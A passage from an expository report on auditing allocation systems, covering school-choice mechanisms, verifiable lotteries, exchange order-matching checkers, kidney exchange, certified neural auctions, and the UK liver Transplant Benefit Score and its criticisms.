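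Grigoryan and Möller therefore find the Boston mechanism easier to audit than deferred acceptance, while Sirguiado and Xie find it less credible. The two results are compatible. Sirguiado and Xie don't count the error in the ring because it leaves everybody worse off. They also assume that pupils don't share their lists. A district worried about favouritism has more reason to use Sirguiado and Xie's ranking, and one worried about faulty software has more reason to use the index.

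Möller's main result on deferred acceptance explains why such an error can go unnoticed. If families see the whole assignment but not each other's lists, a deviation from deferred acceptance is safe from detection exactly when it always produces stable allocations. Announcing deferred acceptance commits a district to respecting priorities, but not to giving pupils the best places those priorities allow. Announcing top trading cycles doesn't even commit a district to making every trade that would benefit both sides. If the district blocks a trade between Ana and Ben, each can believe that the other didn't want it.

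An index of 2 may overstate what parents can do in practice. A wrongly rejected pupil has to find the right family and persuade it to share its file, and a family that got its seat through a favour has good reason to refuse. Larger efforts are possible, though. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*, Marian used crowdsourcing to study New York City's school admission lottery.

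### What to publish, and what to keep private

Publishing every child's place and priorities would reveal a lot about families, because a priority can show where a child lives or whether a sibling attends the school. New York reserves some high school seats for pupils with disabilities, so a list of who filled them would reveal who was disabled. Grigoryan and Möller point out that their index also measures this loss of privacy, because it gives the smallest number of people whose private information someone would need to expose a deviation.

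A less intrusive option is to publish a cutoff for each school, which for a full school is the lowest score among the pupils it admitted. Möller shows that this exposes any unstable allocation, even if families otherwise see only their own scores and results. Suppose Ben has a score of 80 at Y and Cy has 70, and the official gives the seat to Cy. If the district publishes the true cutoff of 70, Ben sees that he beat it. If it publishes 90 instead, Ben sees nothing wrong, but Cy sees that he was admitted with a score 20 points below the cutoff.

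In the second case, however, only the person who got the favour has the evidence. Möller notes that his model leaves out officials who bribe participants to cover up a deviation, and a grateful family may stay quiet without a bribe. Cutoffs therefore protect families better against honest mistakes than against favours. With full disclosure, Ben has the evidence, and he has a reason to complain.

In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan (2026) separate two doubts a family may have. The first is whether the district worked out their child's place correctly, which the family can check if the district either publishes cutoffs or uses a "predictable" procedure, in which applicants learn from taking part. The second is whether the district used the procedure it promised, which the family can check only if the district does both.

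Deferred acceptance can be run so that pupils apply to one school at a time. After each step, the district publishes provisional cutoffs and tells each pupil privately whether she still has a place. Ben would apply to X, learn that Ana's score had put it out of his reach, and then apply to Y. If Y later dropped him, he would expect to see its cutoff rise above his score. The district would have to publish cutoffs that fit what every pupil had seen at every step, without revealing anyone's list or priorities. Hakimov and Raghavan report strong support for their remedies in a laboratory experiment. However, families have to take part in several rounds instead of filling in one form.

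Families can also check the facts that the district holds about them, without information about other children. The Boston tutor needed only one pupil's grades and score, and a parent who knows what distance the software recorded can measure the route and compare. These checks are possible only if the district tells each family which facts it used. The models of credibility mostly treat such facts as correct, although faulty ones caused the errors in both Boston and Gothenburg.

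These checks don't help much if the official can add a seat. In the models, the number of seats is public, but the Gothenburg reviewers warned that some pupils might have received special treatment when individual schools expanded their capacity. If Cy gets an extra seat at Y and the district leaves it out of the published figures, Ben still has the place he would have had, and the other families' results look exactly as they would under the announced rule.

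## What an auditor can check, for written rules and learned models

An auditor checks an allocator's output mostly by comparing the list the rule produced with what people actually received. With access to the district's files, the auditor can find the extra seat that other families can't see. If school Y announced 60 places and 61 children start there in September, somebody added one, and the auditor can ask who. The auditor can also find pupils whom staff placed by hand, as in Boston.

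The inputs, the draw and the rule take more work to check, and the auditor needs a genuine log for all of them. An operator who can edit the log afterwards can make it fit any result. The operator can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file when applications close. A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An auditor can therefore recompute the hash months later and compare it with the published one to see whether anyone has altered the file.

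### Which claims need checking

Families tell the district where they live and which schools their other children attend. English councils have withdrawn school offers after finding that parents gave false addresses. But checking every claim is expensive. In *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) work out which claims a district can leave unchecked under deferred acceptance without changing anyone's place.

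A claim matters to a school's choice only if the child would get in if it were true and miss out if it were false, for at least one combination of answers about the other unchecked claims. Suppose a school has two seats, and lottery numbers put Ana first, Ben second and Cy third. Ana claims to have a sibling at the school, Cy claims an even stronger priority, and Ben claims nothing. Ana gets a seat whether or not she has a sibling there, because only Cy can overtake her. The school needs to check only Cy's claim, which decides whether he or Ben gets the other seat.

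The school checks one claim that matters, works out again which ones still do, and stops when none does. Bansal and colleagues prove that if every school does this at every step, deferred acceptance produces exactly the same applications, provisional places and rejections as if the district had checked everything. They simulated 300 markets, each with 1,000 pupils and 50 schools, in which all claims were true:

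| Claims the district checks | Average number of checks |
|---|---|
| All of them | 4,214 |
| Each one when the pupil first applies to that school | 1,577 |
| Only those that could change a school's choice | 1,000 |
| Only those of pupils provisionally placed at that school | 803 |

The least demanding method, which checks only claims at each pupil's final school, can give the wrong result when a claim is false. Suppose X and Y have one seat each. Ana likes X best, Cy likes Y best, and Ben will accept only X. Ben falsely claims a priority at X and displaces Ana. She applies to Y and displaces Cy, who then applies to X and displaces Ben because Cy has a stronger, genuine claim there. Ben ends up without a seat, so nobody checks his claim, but it has left Ana and Cy each with the school the other wanted. Such cases seem to be rare. Bansal and colleagues took 12,500 claims that had mattered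 at some point but didn't concern the claimant's final school, and made them false one at a time. Only 37 changed the final assignment, affecting about four pupils on average.

Under selective checking, a family can't gain by lying, since the district checks a claim whenever it could affect admission. But a child with no priority at a school loses nothing by claiming one, so a district may still want a penalty to discourage false claims. The model assumes that checks are always accurate. Even an accurate check can confirm a fact that a family has arranged to gain priority. In Vienna, temporary address registrations around school enrolment have raised doubts about whether admissions are fair.

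### Checking the draw

One result can't show whether a draw was random, so the auditor has to look at how the operator produced it. Computer lotteries usually start from a seed, a number from which the software calculates the whole order. Anyone with the seed, the program and the list of applicants can repeat the calculation. But an official who wants a particular child to come first among 100 applicants can try one seed after another until that happens. This takes about 100 attempts on average, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second, and the seed he reports will still reproduce the order.

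One remedy is to commit to a seed in advance. The district publishes the seed's fingerprint before applications open and reveals the seed after they close, so the auditor can check that they match. The seed has to be long, or outsiders could find it by computing the fingerprint of every possible seed. The official chooses the seed without knowing who will apply, but he still knows it while applications come in. If a child's position in the file affects the result, he can tell a friend when to apply. He can also claim to have lost the seed if he dislikes the outcome.

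The alternative is to take the seed from a public source that nobody involved controls, such as the winning numbers of a state lottery held after applications close. The district must announce beforehand which drawing it will use and exactly how it will turn the numbers into an order. Otherwise it could try several drawings or methods and keep the result it liked. It can also combine the public numbers with a secret seed it committed to in advance, so that someone who rigged the state lottery would still need to know the secret to control the order.

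If two kidney patients, A and C, have equal claims, the programme could announce that an even number gives the kidney to A and an odd number gives it to C. Both patients could then check a random choice that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

### Rules with one right answer

Deferred acceptance has only one correct result once the inputs and the random draw are fixed, so an auditor can rerun it and compare the results. The same is true of price-time priority on a stock exchange, though showing this takes some work. American regulators have penalised the New York Stock Exchange for breaking its own stated rules, including in a case where its affiliate NYSE Arca failed to execute certain trades. Individual traders see too little of the market to notice most such errors.

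Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, describe continuous trading by three properties:

- Price-time priority: an incoming order can trade with a waiting order only if it completely fills every waiting order with a better price, or with the same price and an earlier time.
- Positive bid-ask spread: after the engine has processed an order, every waiting buyer offers less than every waiting seller asks, so no possible trade is left undone.
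- Conservation: the engine doesn't lose, invent or alter orders, and a partly filled order keeps its price, its time and whatever quantity remains.

Suppose Dora offers 100 shares at 10.00, Emil then does the same, and a buyer bids 10.00 for 150. If the buyer got fewer than 150, he would still be waiting while a seller asked no more than his bid, which would violate the second property. Conservation means he can't get more than 150. Priority means Emil sells nothing until Dora has sold all 100. So Dora sells 100, Emil sells 50, and Emil's other 50 keep their place in the queue.

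Any engine with these properties therefore produces the same trades and leaves the same orders waiting. The next order then arrives at the same order book, so the argument applies again to it and to each later order that day. The proof determines who trades with whom and how much, but allows any price between the two orders' limits, so an auditor has to check the exchange's pricing rule separately.

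Garg and Sarswat wrote their proofs in Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They also wrote a matching program, proved that it has the three properties, and turned it into a checker. The checker processes the exchange's orders again and compares the resulting trades with those in the exchange's log. If the trades differ, the exchange has broken at least one of the properties or its log is faulty. The auditor doesn't need to see the exchange's own software.

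They tried the checker on real data for two stocks. For the first, with about 16,000 instructions, everything matched. For the second, with about 15,000, the checker found a mismatch, because an instruction to delete an order appeared in the log before the order itself. Nothing suggests that this favoured anyone, but people reading the log would probably miss this sort of fault.

The first checker would have needed a few days for ten million orders, because its running time grew with the square of the number of orders. In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, Garg and Sarswat (2024) store the waiting orders in search trees instead of lists and prove that the results are identical. The new version processed ten million randomly generated orders in under two minutes, so a regulator could plausibly check a busy day's trading the same evening.

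The checker accepts the exchange's timestamps as given, so if it used the engine's own timestamps, it would find nothing wrong in the London races where a later message beat the first to arrive. An auditor would also need the gateway records to catch those races.

Batch auctions leave slightly more freedom in who trades with whom. *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) studies auctions that trade as many shares as possible at a single price and break ties by arrival time. It proves that these rules determine how much each order trades, but not how orders are paired. If two buyers and two sellers each trade 100 shares, either buyer can be paired with either seller. The auditor therefore compares each order's total with the total the rules require and checks that all trades took place at one price.

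### Kidney plans that tie

In kidney exchange, many plans may be equally good, so a difference between the auditor's plan and the programme's does not prove that the programme made an error. The auditor needs proof that no better plan existed and that the programme chose among the best plans by the lottery it had promised.

Checking a proof that a plan is the best can be much easier than finding the plan. Suppose the programme allows only cycles. It gives each pair a number, zero or higher, so that the numbers in every possible cycle add up to at least the count of transplants in that cycle. No plan uses a pair twice, so no plan can achieve more transplants than the sum of all the numbers. In the earlier pool, where pair 2 can either swap with pair 1 or form a cycle of three with pairs 3 and 4, the programme can give pair 2 the number 3 and everyone else 0. The sum is 3, so no plan can achieve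 more transplants than the cycle of three.

Sometimes even the lowest ceiling the method can give is above the true maximum. If three pairs can all swap with one another and the programme allows only swaps, the method gives a ceiling of 3, but swaps always serve an even number of patients, so the true maximum is 2. The programme then has to add arguments like this one to its proof. If it allows cycles of three, a complete proof may have to cover very many cases.

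Proving that the plan is optimal doesn't rule out favouritism. If the best plans serve either A or C, an operator who always picks A will pass every test. To prevent this, the programme can fix the list of best plans and each plan's probability, then use a public random number to select one. Random serial dictatorship makes the audit simpler because once the draw has put the pairs in order, only one set of patients is correct, and the auditor can again compare results.

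### Replaying a learned model

An auditor can also rerun a neural network if the operator has kept its exact settings, the inputs and any random seed. The output should be the same, apart from small rounding differences. If the operator published a fingerprint of the settings in advance, the auditor can use it to check that nobody has replaced the network since.

Replaying a decision confirms that the stated model made it, but doesn't show that the model follows any rule a person could state. For CPO-FOAM, the trained order-matching network, a replay could confirm that Dora's earlier order lost to Emil's, but it wouldn't show why. If the network itself counts as the rule, then every decision it makes is correct by definition, and the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

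Perhaps the auditor could find a rule by looking inside the learned model. In November 2026, Kong, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, on a network trained to run auctions with two bidders and five items. They separated the network's internal signals into 512 features, each active in some auctions and not in others. For 165 of these features, turning the feature up or down moved some result, such as the seller's revenue, steadily in the predicted direction.

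Explaining the features worked less well. A language model described when each feature is active, and the same model, working separately, used the descriptions to predict whether the features would be active in new auctions. The features were active in about half of the test cases. When the model predicted that a feature would be active, it was right 63% of the time, and it found 67% of the active cases. For one description, which linked a feature to bidders who gained little, only 35% of the model's predictions of activity were right.

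These methods can help diagnose a particular result. Kong and colleagues examined an auction in which almost nothing sold, and traced the lack of sales to features that suppress trade. But the descriptions are wrong too often to serve as a rule for checking decisions, even in an auction with two bidders.

### Limits on what a lie can gain

An auditor who can't state a network's rule may still be able to prove something about its behaviour. Most of this work concerns auctions and asks how much a bidder can gain by lying. Researchers call this gain regret:

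regret = the bidder's benefit from the best possible bid − the benefit from an honest bid,

where the other bids stay the same and both benefits use what the items are really worth to the bidder. Strategy-proof auctions have a regret of zero. RegretNet, an influential design from 2019, trains a network to raise revenue while keeping regret low.

Developers usually estimate regret by having software search for profitable lies. If the search misses the most profitable lie, the estimate is too low. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (2026) warns that it can be far too low, which makes an auction's reported revenue look better than it should. According to the paper, getting a stable estimate may take hundreds of hours.

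Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) were the first to calculate guaranteed upper limits on regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying, in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*. They modified RegretNet so that they could write the whole network as equations with some yes-or-no variables, which lets a solver find the best lie with certainty. In one network for two bidders and two items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, the ordinary search gave an average regret of 0.008, while the certified figure was 0.013. But each certificate covers only one set of valuations, and a bidder with different valuations might gain more.

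*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) proves strategy-proofness for every possible bid when there is a single item. The proof relies on the economist Roger Myerson's result that a single-item auction is strategy-proof if a winner who raises her bid still wins, and if she pays the lowest bid that would have won. A solver searches for a bidder who wins with one bid but loses with a higher one while the other bids stay the same. If it proves that no such case exists, and the winner pays that lowest bid, no bidder can gain by lying.

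The guarantee reduces revenue only slightly. With two bidders, these auctions earned on average 0.26% less than the upper bound for any auction of this kind, and with five bidders 0.87% less. But the networks are small, with only two layers of 20 units. With five bidders and somewhat larger networks, with layers of 50 units, verification took between 21 and 100 minutes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes certification as a tool for restricted settings so far.

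Strategy-proofness is also only one of the things an auditor might care about. A school system that always let the superintendent's nephew choose first, followed by everyone else in a fixed order, would be strategy-proof even though it favors the nephew.

### Letting AI write the rule

An AI system can write an allocation rule instead of acting as one. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) have a language model write the part of an auction program that decides who wins. Human-written code then corrects each proposal. If a winner could lose by bidding more, this code raises her price to the bid above which she always wins. The system estimates each corrected auction's revenue by simulation, and the language model uses the best programs to write new ones. In special cases, the system rediscovered Myerson's optimal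 auction.

The result is ordinary code that people can read, test and try to prove things about. The guarantee comes from the correction step, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the rest. But a badly written proposal may need such a large increase that the item often goes unsold.

Proofs about code take a lot of work. Garg and Sarswat wrote about 6,000 lines of Coq to verify order matching. If AI could do more of this work, a school district or a transplant programme might be able to afford a verified checker of its own.

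An auditor has good reason to prefer AI that writes a checkable rule over AI that makes the allocations itself, at least when the two perform about equally well. Some judgements, such as how long a patient will survive, may not fit into a short program. A written rule can then use a model's prediction as an input, but an auditor who reruns the rule can confirm only that it used the prediction correctly, not that the prediction was accurate.

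### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assign pupils to schools or decide who is eligible for essential public services. Providers must prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Institutions that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of its main elements and the system's role in it. The high-risk duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027.

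Under the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, people subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The operator of a neural network can find that explanation hard to give, even with a perfect log.

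The AI Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a district's deferred acceptance software probably falls outside it. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that carries out a rule written by a language model and adopted by a committee.

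## Aiming at results: predicted benefit and the UK liver scheme

An allocator built around an outcome target gives each good to whoever would make some measure of results as large as possible. In formal terms, let *b*(*i*, *j*) be the benefit that patient *i* can expect from organ *j*, such as the extra years of life that a model predicts. Let *x*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if that patient gets that organ and 0 if not. The allocator then solves this problem:

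maximise the sum of *b*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*i*, *j*) over all patients and organs, such that no patient gets more than one organ and no organ goes to more than one patient.

Designers can add fairness constraints. For example, they can require that the shares of men and women who get an organ differ by at most five percentage points. They can also replace the sum with another measure, such as the position of whoever ends up worst off.

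### One liver, two patients

Suppose Ruth, who is 64, would live for six months without a liver transplant and eight years with one. Omar, who is 30, would live for three years without a transplant and 30 years with one. A liver that suits them both becomes available. Last year, 60% of patients over 60 on the waiting list got a liver, compared with 50% of those under 40.

| Target | Ruth | Omar | Who gets the liver |
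|---|---|---|---|
| Most years gained (utilitarian) | 7.5 years | 27 years | Omar |
| Worst off first (least time left without a transplant) | 0.5 years | 3 years | Ruth |
| Equal rates between age groups | 60% served | 50% served | Omar |

A utilitarian target adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. An equal-rates target does not take into account how ill either patient is, so if the two percentages were swapped, Ruth would get the liver. Who is worst off is also debatable. Ruth has less time left, but Omar would die at 33, having lived about half as long as she already has.

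### The case for judging by results

Hospitals keep waiting lists because there are too few organs for the people who need them. On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK's liver list, according to the *Liver Transplantation Report* from NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation and allocation. The shortage has since worsened. Hits Radio reported in *Health officials make plea after ‘sharp’ decline in organ donation* that deceased donation in September 2026 was 9% lower than a year earlier.

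Suppose a second liver will arrive in a year. If Omar registered first and the hospital serves patients in order of registration, he gets the first liver and Ruth dies before the second arrives. If the hospital treats Ruth first, Omar can wait, and both of them live. With the queue, the same rule applies to everyone and an auditor would find no errors, but Ruth loses seven and a half years of life and Omar only avoids a wait.

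A defender of procedures could reply that the hospital should have published a rule that puts urgent patients first. That rule would be better mainly because more people would survive under it, which is a judgement about results.

The example also shows a weakness of outcome targets. If the hospital compares Ruth and Omar for the first liver alone, Omar gets it under the utilitarian target, and Ruth dies. To get the best total, the hospital has to consider later livers too, but a score that ranks patients for one liver at a time leaves them out.

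### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Before 2018, most livers from donors who had died of brain injuries went to the transplant centre whose zone the donor was in. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the change began in November 2013, when a working group started comparing ways to offer livers to adults. Its task was to find the one that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers.

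The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered: need (the sickest first), utility (the longest life with the new liver) and benefit (the most time gained). These correspond to the three rules that Das compares. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. The working group recommended allocating by benefit in 2014, and the National Liver Offering Scheme began in March 2018.

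The scheme ranks most adults by their Transplant Benefit Score:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

Statistical models estimate both figures from the records of past patients. The original score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The policy in force since October 2025 lists 16 and six. The facts about the patient include age, blood test results and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of their tumours. Those about the donor include age, cause of death and diabetes. The list doesn't show how much each fact counts. For example, the policy lists whether the patient is in hospital, but NHSBT's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* notes that this factor was set to zero in May 2023 for patients without cancer.

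A patient's score depends on the donor, so it differs from one liver to the next. NHSBT offers each liver to the patient with the highest score and, if that offer fails, to the patient with the next highest score. It calculates scores to five decimal places, so ties are unlikely. If one occurs, the patient with the lower registration number comes first.

The score decides only some cases. The scheme is famous for its algorithm, but it also relies on queues, a random draw and doctors' judgement. People whose livers have suddenly failed come before everyone else and queue by time of registration. About half of all donated livers come from donors whose hearts have stopped, and these livers go first to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. When a liver reaches the main adult list, the software has a 10% chance of sending it to a separate list for people with less common reasons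 for needing a transplant, who mostly queue by waiting time.

### Why older patients came first

The score doesn't count survival beyond five years. Each of its two predictions is the average time that patients like this one would be alive during the next five years. Ruth gains 4.5 years from the liver, because she would live through all five years instead of half a year. Omar gains only two, because he would live for three of the five years without it. The liver goes to Ruth, and the score leaves out the other 25 years that Omar would gain.

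The developers chose five years because they had data for that period and not for a longer one. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that the cap would underestimate the benefit to younger adults. "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives", it wrote. The warning is quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

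Narayanan and colleagues also explain that the cap makes the score mostly a measure of need, although its stated purpose is to measure benefit. About 85% of transplant patients survive for at least five years, so the models predict about 4.5 years of survival with a transplant for almost everyone. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how soon each patient would die without a transplant. Younger people tend to survive longer without one, so they score lower.

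In 2023 Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHSBT rejected a similar claim about people under 40, saying that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and 285 more through other routes. Younger patients could therefore get a liver, but these figures don't show whether they had a fair chance of one.

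TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. Differences in their illnesses could partly explain this gap. A 2024 modelling study, quoted by seven patient organisations in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), provides stronger evidence. It found that the score predicted more benefit for older patients, even some not ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients with severe disease.

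Omar can wait and Ruth can't, which is a good reason to treat her first if another liver will come in time for him. But more patients like Ruth keep joining the list, so Omar could lose to one after another until he is too ill for surgery. For most patients, the scheme gives no credit for time spent waiting. According to the British Liver Trust, this is because research found that giving such credit would not serve need, utility or benefit.

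### The fault that affected cancer patients

The scheme used separate models for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, pointed out that the models absurdly predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who didn't have cancer. That made a transplant look less beneficial for cancer patients, and for about the first three years of the scheme they rarely got livers through the score.

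The two models drew on different sets of records, and perhaps the cancer patients in those records were younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could fit its own patients reasonably well and still give misleading results when NHSBT compared scores across the two groups. The fault wasn't obvious from the weights in either model, and someone had to run simulated patients through both to find it. An auditor who only recalculated patients' scores would have found them all correct.

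NHSBT updated the models' estimates in October 2022. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes an alternative score that uses one model for both groups.

A reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues thought its criticism went too far, and cited research suggesting that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and that their cancer may return after an early transplant. These findings could justify a lower priority for some of them, but they don't make it plausible that cancer helps people live longer.

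### What the 2025 review decided

In April 2025, during a formal review of the scheme, the seven patient organisations asked NHSBT to publish the calculation clearly and submit it to peer review. They also wanted it to reconsider the weight given to age and to count years gained after the first five more heavily, now that longer records exist. Their third main request was that the scheme consider quality of life. One patient who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The score counts such a year the same as a year in good health.

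The review committee recommended a score based on need. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to a late draft of its report, dated September 2025. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that typically appears in early adulthood. According to its response, the committee wanted the new score to include quality of life and more clinical factors, and not to use age without adjustment. It also recommended:

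- an appeals process, to start immediately
- standard extra points for certain diagnoses
- a tool with which people can calculate scores
- a simpler system that NHSBT can update quickly, because some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished and the work was moving into implementation. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter about the cancer fault, is one of the two people leading that work. NHSBT's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports that statisticians were already examining the effects the recommendations would have. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

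Since the old score already measured mostly need, switching to need may change the ranking less than it seems. How the scheme treats age, quality of life and appeals could matter more. Need is also easier to check. The British Liver Trust says doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant, but struggle to predict how long someone will live after one. The drawback of ranking by need is that the sickest patients may die sooner after surgery, when someone else could have used the liver for longer.

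Quality of life is harder to measure than the risk of death, and PSC Support agrees that there are few validated tools for it. Awarding points for it would also give patients and doctors a reason to exaggerate. A patient who knows that severe itching earns points may describe it differently, but cannot exaggerate a blood test result.

### The case against predictive optimisation

In an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan and colleagues argued that using predictions to make decisions about people has recurring flaws and that institutions should often reject it. They don't reject it outright for allocating livers, because thousands of people may need one, decisions have to be quick, and health is often easier to predict than crime. They also accept that the new scheme saves more lives than the old one.

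One objection is that predictions about individuals are often wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because other people crash the same kind of red sports car. A liver patient may likewise differ from past patients with the same test results in ways the records don't show.

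But every method of allocation has this problem or a worse one. Doctors also judge patients by their experience of earlier ones, and a queue ignores differences between patients. The UK's previous measure of severity was also a statistical formula, though it used only a few blood markers. Prediction error is therefore a reason to reject a score only if another method would do better. A partial lottery could spread the harm from random errors, but a systematic error, like the one that affected cancer patients, needs correcting.

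The chapter also warns that a prediction may not show what an action would achieve. Police who can predict crimes accurately don't necessarily know how to prevent them. The liver score is better designed than many systems in this respect because it is meant to estimate the difference a transplant would make, but the five-year cap removes much of that advantage.

Another objection is that the target may be a poor substitute for the real goal. One American health system chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Less money was spent on black patients than on equally ill patients of other races, so the software underestimated how much they would benefit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that cost was a poor choice of target only if the system wanted to improve health, and that the goal itself was the problem if it wanted to cut costs.

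The five-year cap looks like a poor substitute for a reasonable goal. The developers wanted to add years of life, but they measured only the years they had data for. An explicit target at least makes such a mistake easier to find. The patient group spotted this one before the scheme ranked anybody, which would have been much harder if the same preference had been hidden in the habits of seven transplant centres. But the cap remained after the launch in 2018 and the revision in 2022, so seeing the problem was not enough to get it fixed.

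Narayanan and colleagues also argue that prediction favours utilitarian goals because these are easiest to calculate. Many people think that someone born with liver disease deserves a liver more than someone who drank heavily, but no committee would want to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking. This is a fair warning against choosing a goal for convenience, but it doesn't show that prediction has to serve utilitarian goals. A score that puts the sickest first also relies on predictions, and designers can add limits such as equal rates across age groups.

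A utilitarian target may also need limits on the predictions it uses. Patients who stop taking their medicine are more likely to lose the new liver, so a score that maximised benefit would rank them lower if their behaviour could be predicted. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defends using such predictions if they are accurate enough, because ignoring them would lead to more deaths. It also reports a survey of 172 British adults on which predictions should count. Most accepted predictions of medicine-taking (79%) and future drinking (77%), but few accepted predictions of future crime (25%) or contribution to society (21%). The respondents seemed to want livers allocated to maximise health benefits rather than overall good.

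A further objection is that the people being scored have no say. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found out about the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the NHS to explain, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. No doctor could override the score, and she couldn't appeal. She later found a web app, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that calculated scores and showed her how much age affected them. Her experience suggests that patients can learn a good deal about such a system if they are able to try it.

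Patients also had little formal power over the rule. NHSBT's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives votes on the liver group to doctors from each transplant centre and a representative for child patients, but lists no patients as members. The programme manager Laura Barton reported in the *Medical Director Bulletin* that by the end of 2025 NHSBT had recruited patient partners for all its organ advisory groups, which now can't reach a quorum without them.

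Appeals also carry a risk. If Omar wins a liver on appeal, another patient loses it, perhaps one who is too ill to appeal or doesn't know how. In Boston, parents who understood the school system well gained at the expense of those who didn't. An appeals panel could reduce this risk by correcting factual errors, applying published exceptions, and giving every patient with the same condition the same exception, whether or not they asked for it.

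## Checking whether the results were better

Suppose the hospital gives the liver to Ruth, and she lives for eight more years. To know whether this was the better choice, we would also have to know how long Omar would have lived with the same liver. We can't know that, because he didn't get it.

If *Y*(1) is the number of years a patient would live with an organ and *Y*(0) is the number the same patient would live without it, the benefit is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). The records can contain only one of these two numbers, and statisticians call the missing one a counterfactual. The UK's benefit score estimates both for every patient, so at least one of the estimates can never be checked against what happened to that patient.

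### What past records leave out

A model can estimate the missing number from similar patients, but doctors chose which of those patients got an organ. If surgeons used to operate on people over 70 only when they were unusually fit, the survival records for that age group come from unusually fit people. A model trained on them will overestimate how long an ordinary 72-year-old would survive, unless the records show what made the others fitter.

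Estimates of survival without a transplant can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose 20 of 100 waiting patients would die within a year without a transplant, and doctors find livers for ten of those 20. Ten of the 90 patients who went without then die, or 11%, although the risk for the whole group without transplants was 20%. Statisticians can correct for this only as far as the records show who was sickest.

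Collecting more data doesn't necessarily fix such errors. If a model wrongly predicts that some group will do badly after surgery, few people in that group get organs, so there are few records that could prove the model wrong.

Results also take years to arrive. NHSBT revised the liver score's estimates in October 2022, so the first patients to get livers under the revised score won't reach its five-year horizon until October 2027. By then a score based on need may have replaced it.

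### Before and after 2018

The simplest check compares results before and after a rule changes. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, makes this comparison for the liver scheme's early years. Deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), and patients lived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005). Chance alone would rarely produce such large differences, but the p-values don't show that the score caused them. Some of the researchers are members of the NHSBT group that advised on the scheme.

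Survival from the day of surgery would be a more misleading measure than survival from registration, because a scheme could raise it by operating only on the healthiest patients and leaving the others to die on the waiting list.

The latest monitoring report found, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dates from October 2025. It follows adults on the ordinary list, grouped by when they registered, in years starting on 20 March:

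| Registered | Got a transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | not given |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half-year) |
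| 2024/25 (first half-year) | 62% | 8% | not yet known |

The last two columns also count patients who moved to the super-urgent list. One-year survival after surgery did not change significantly.

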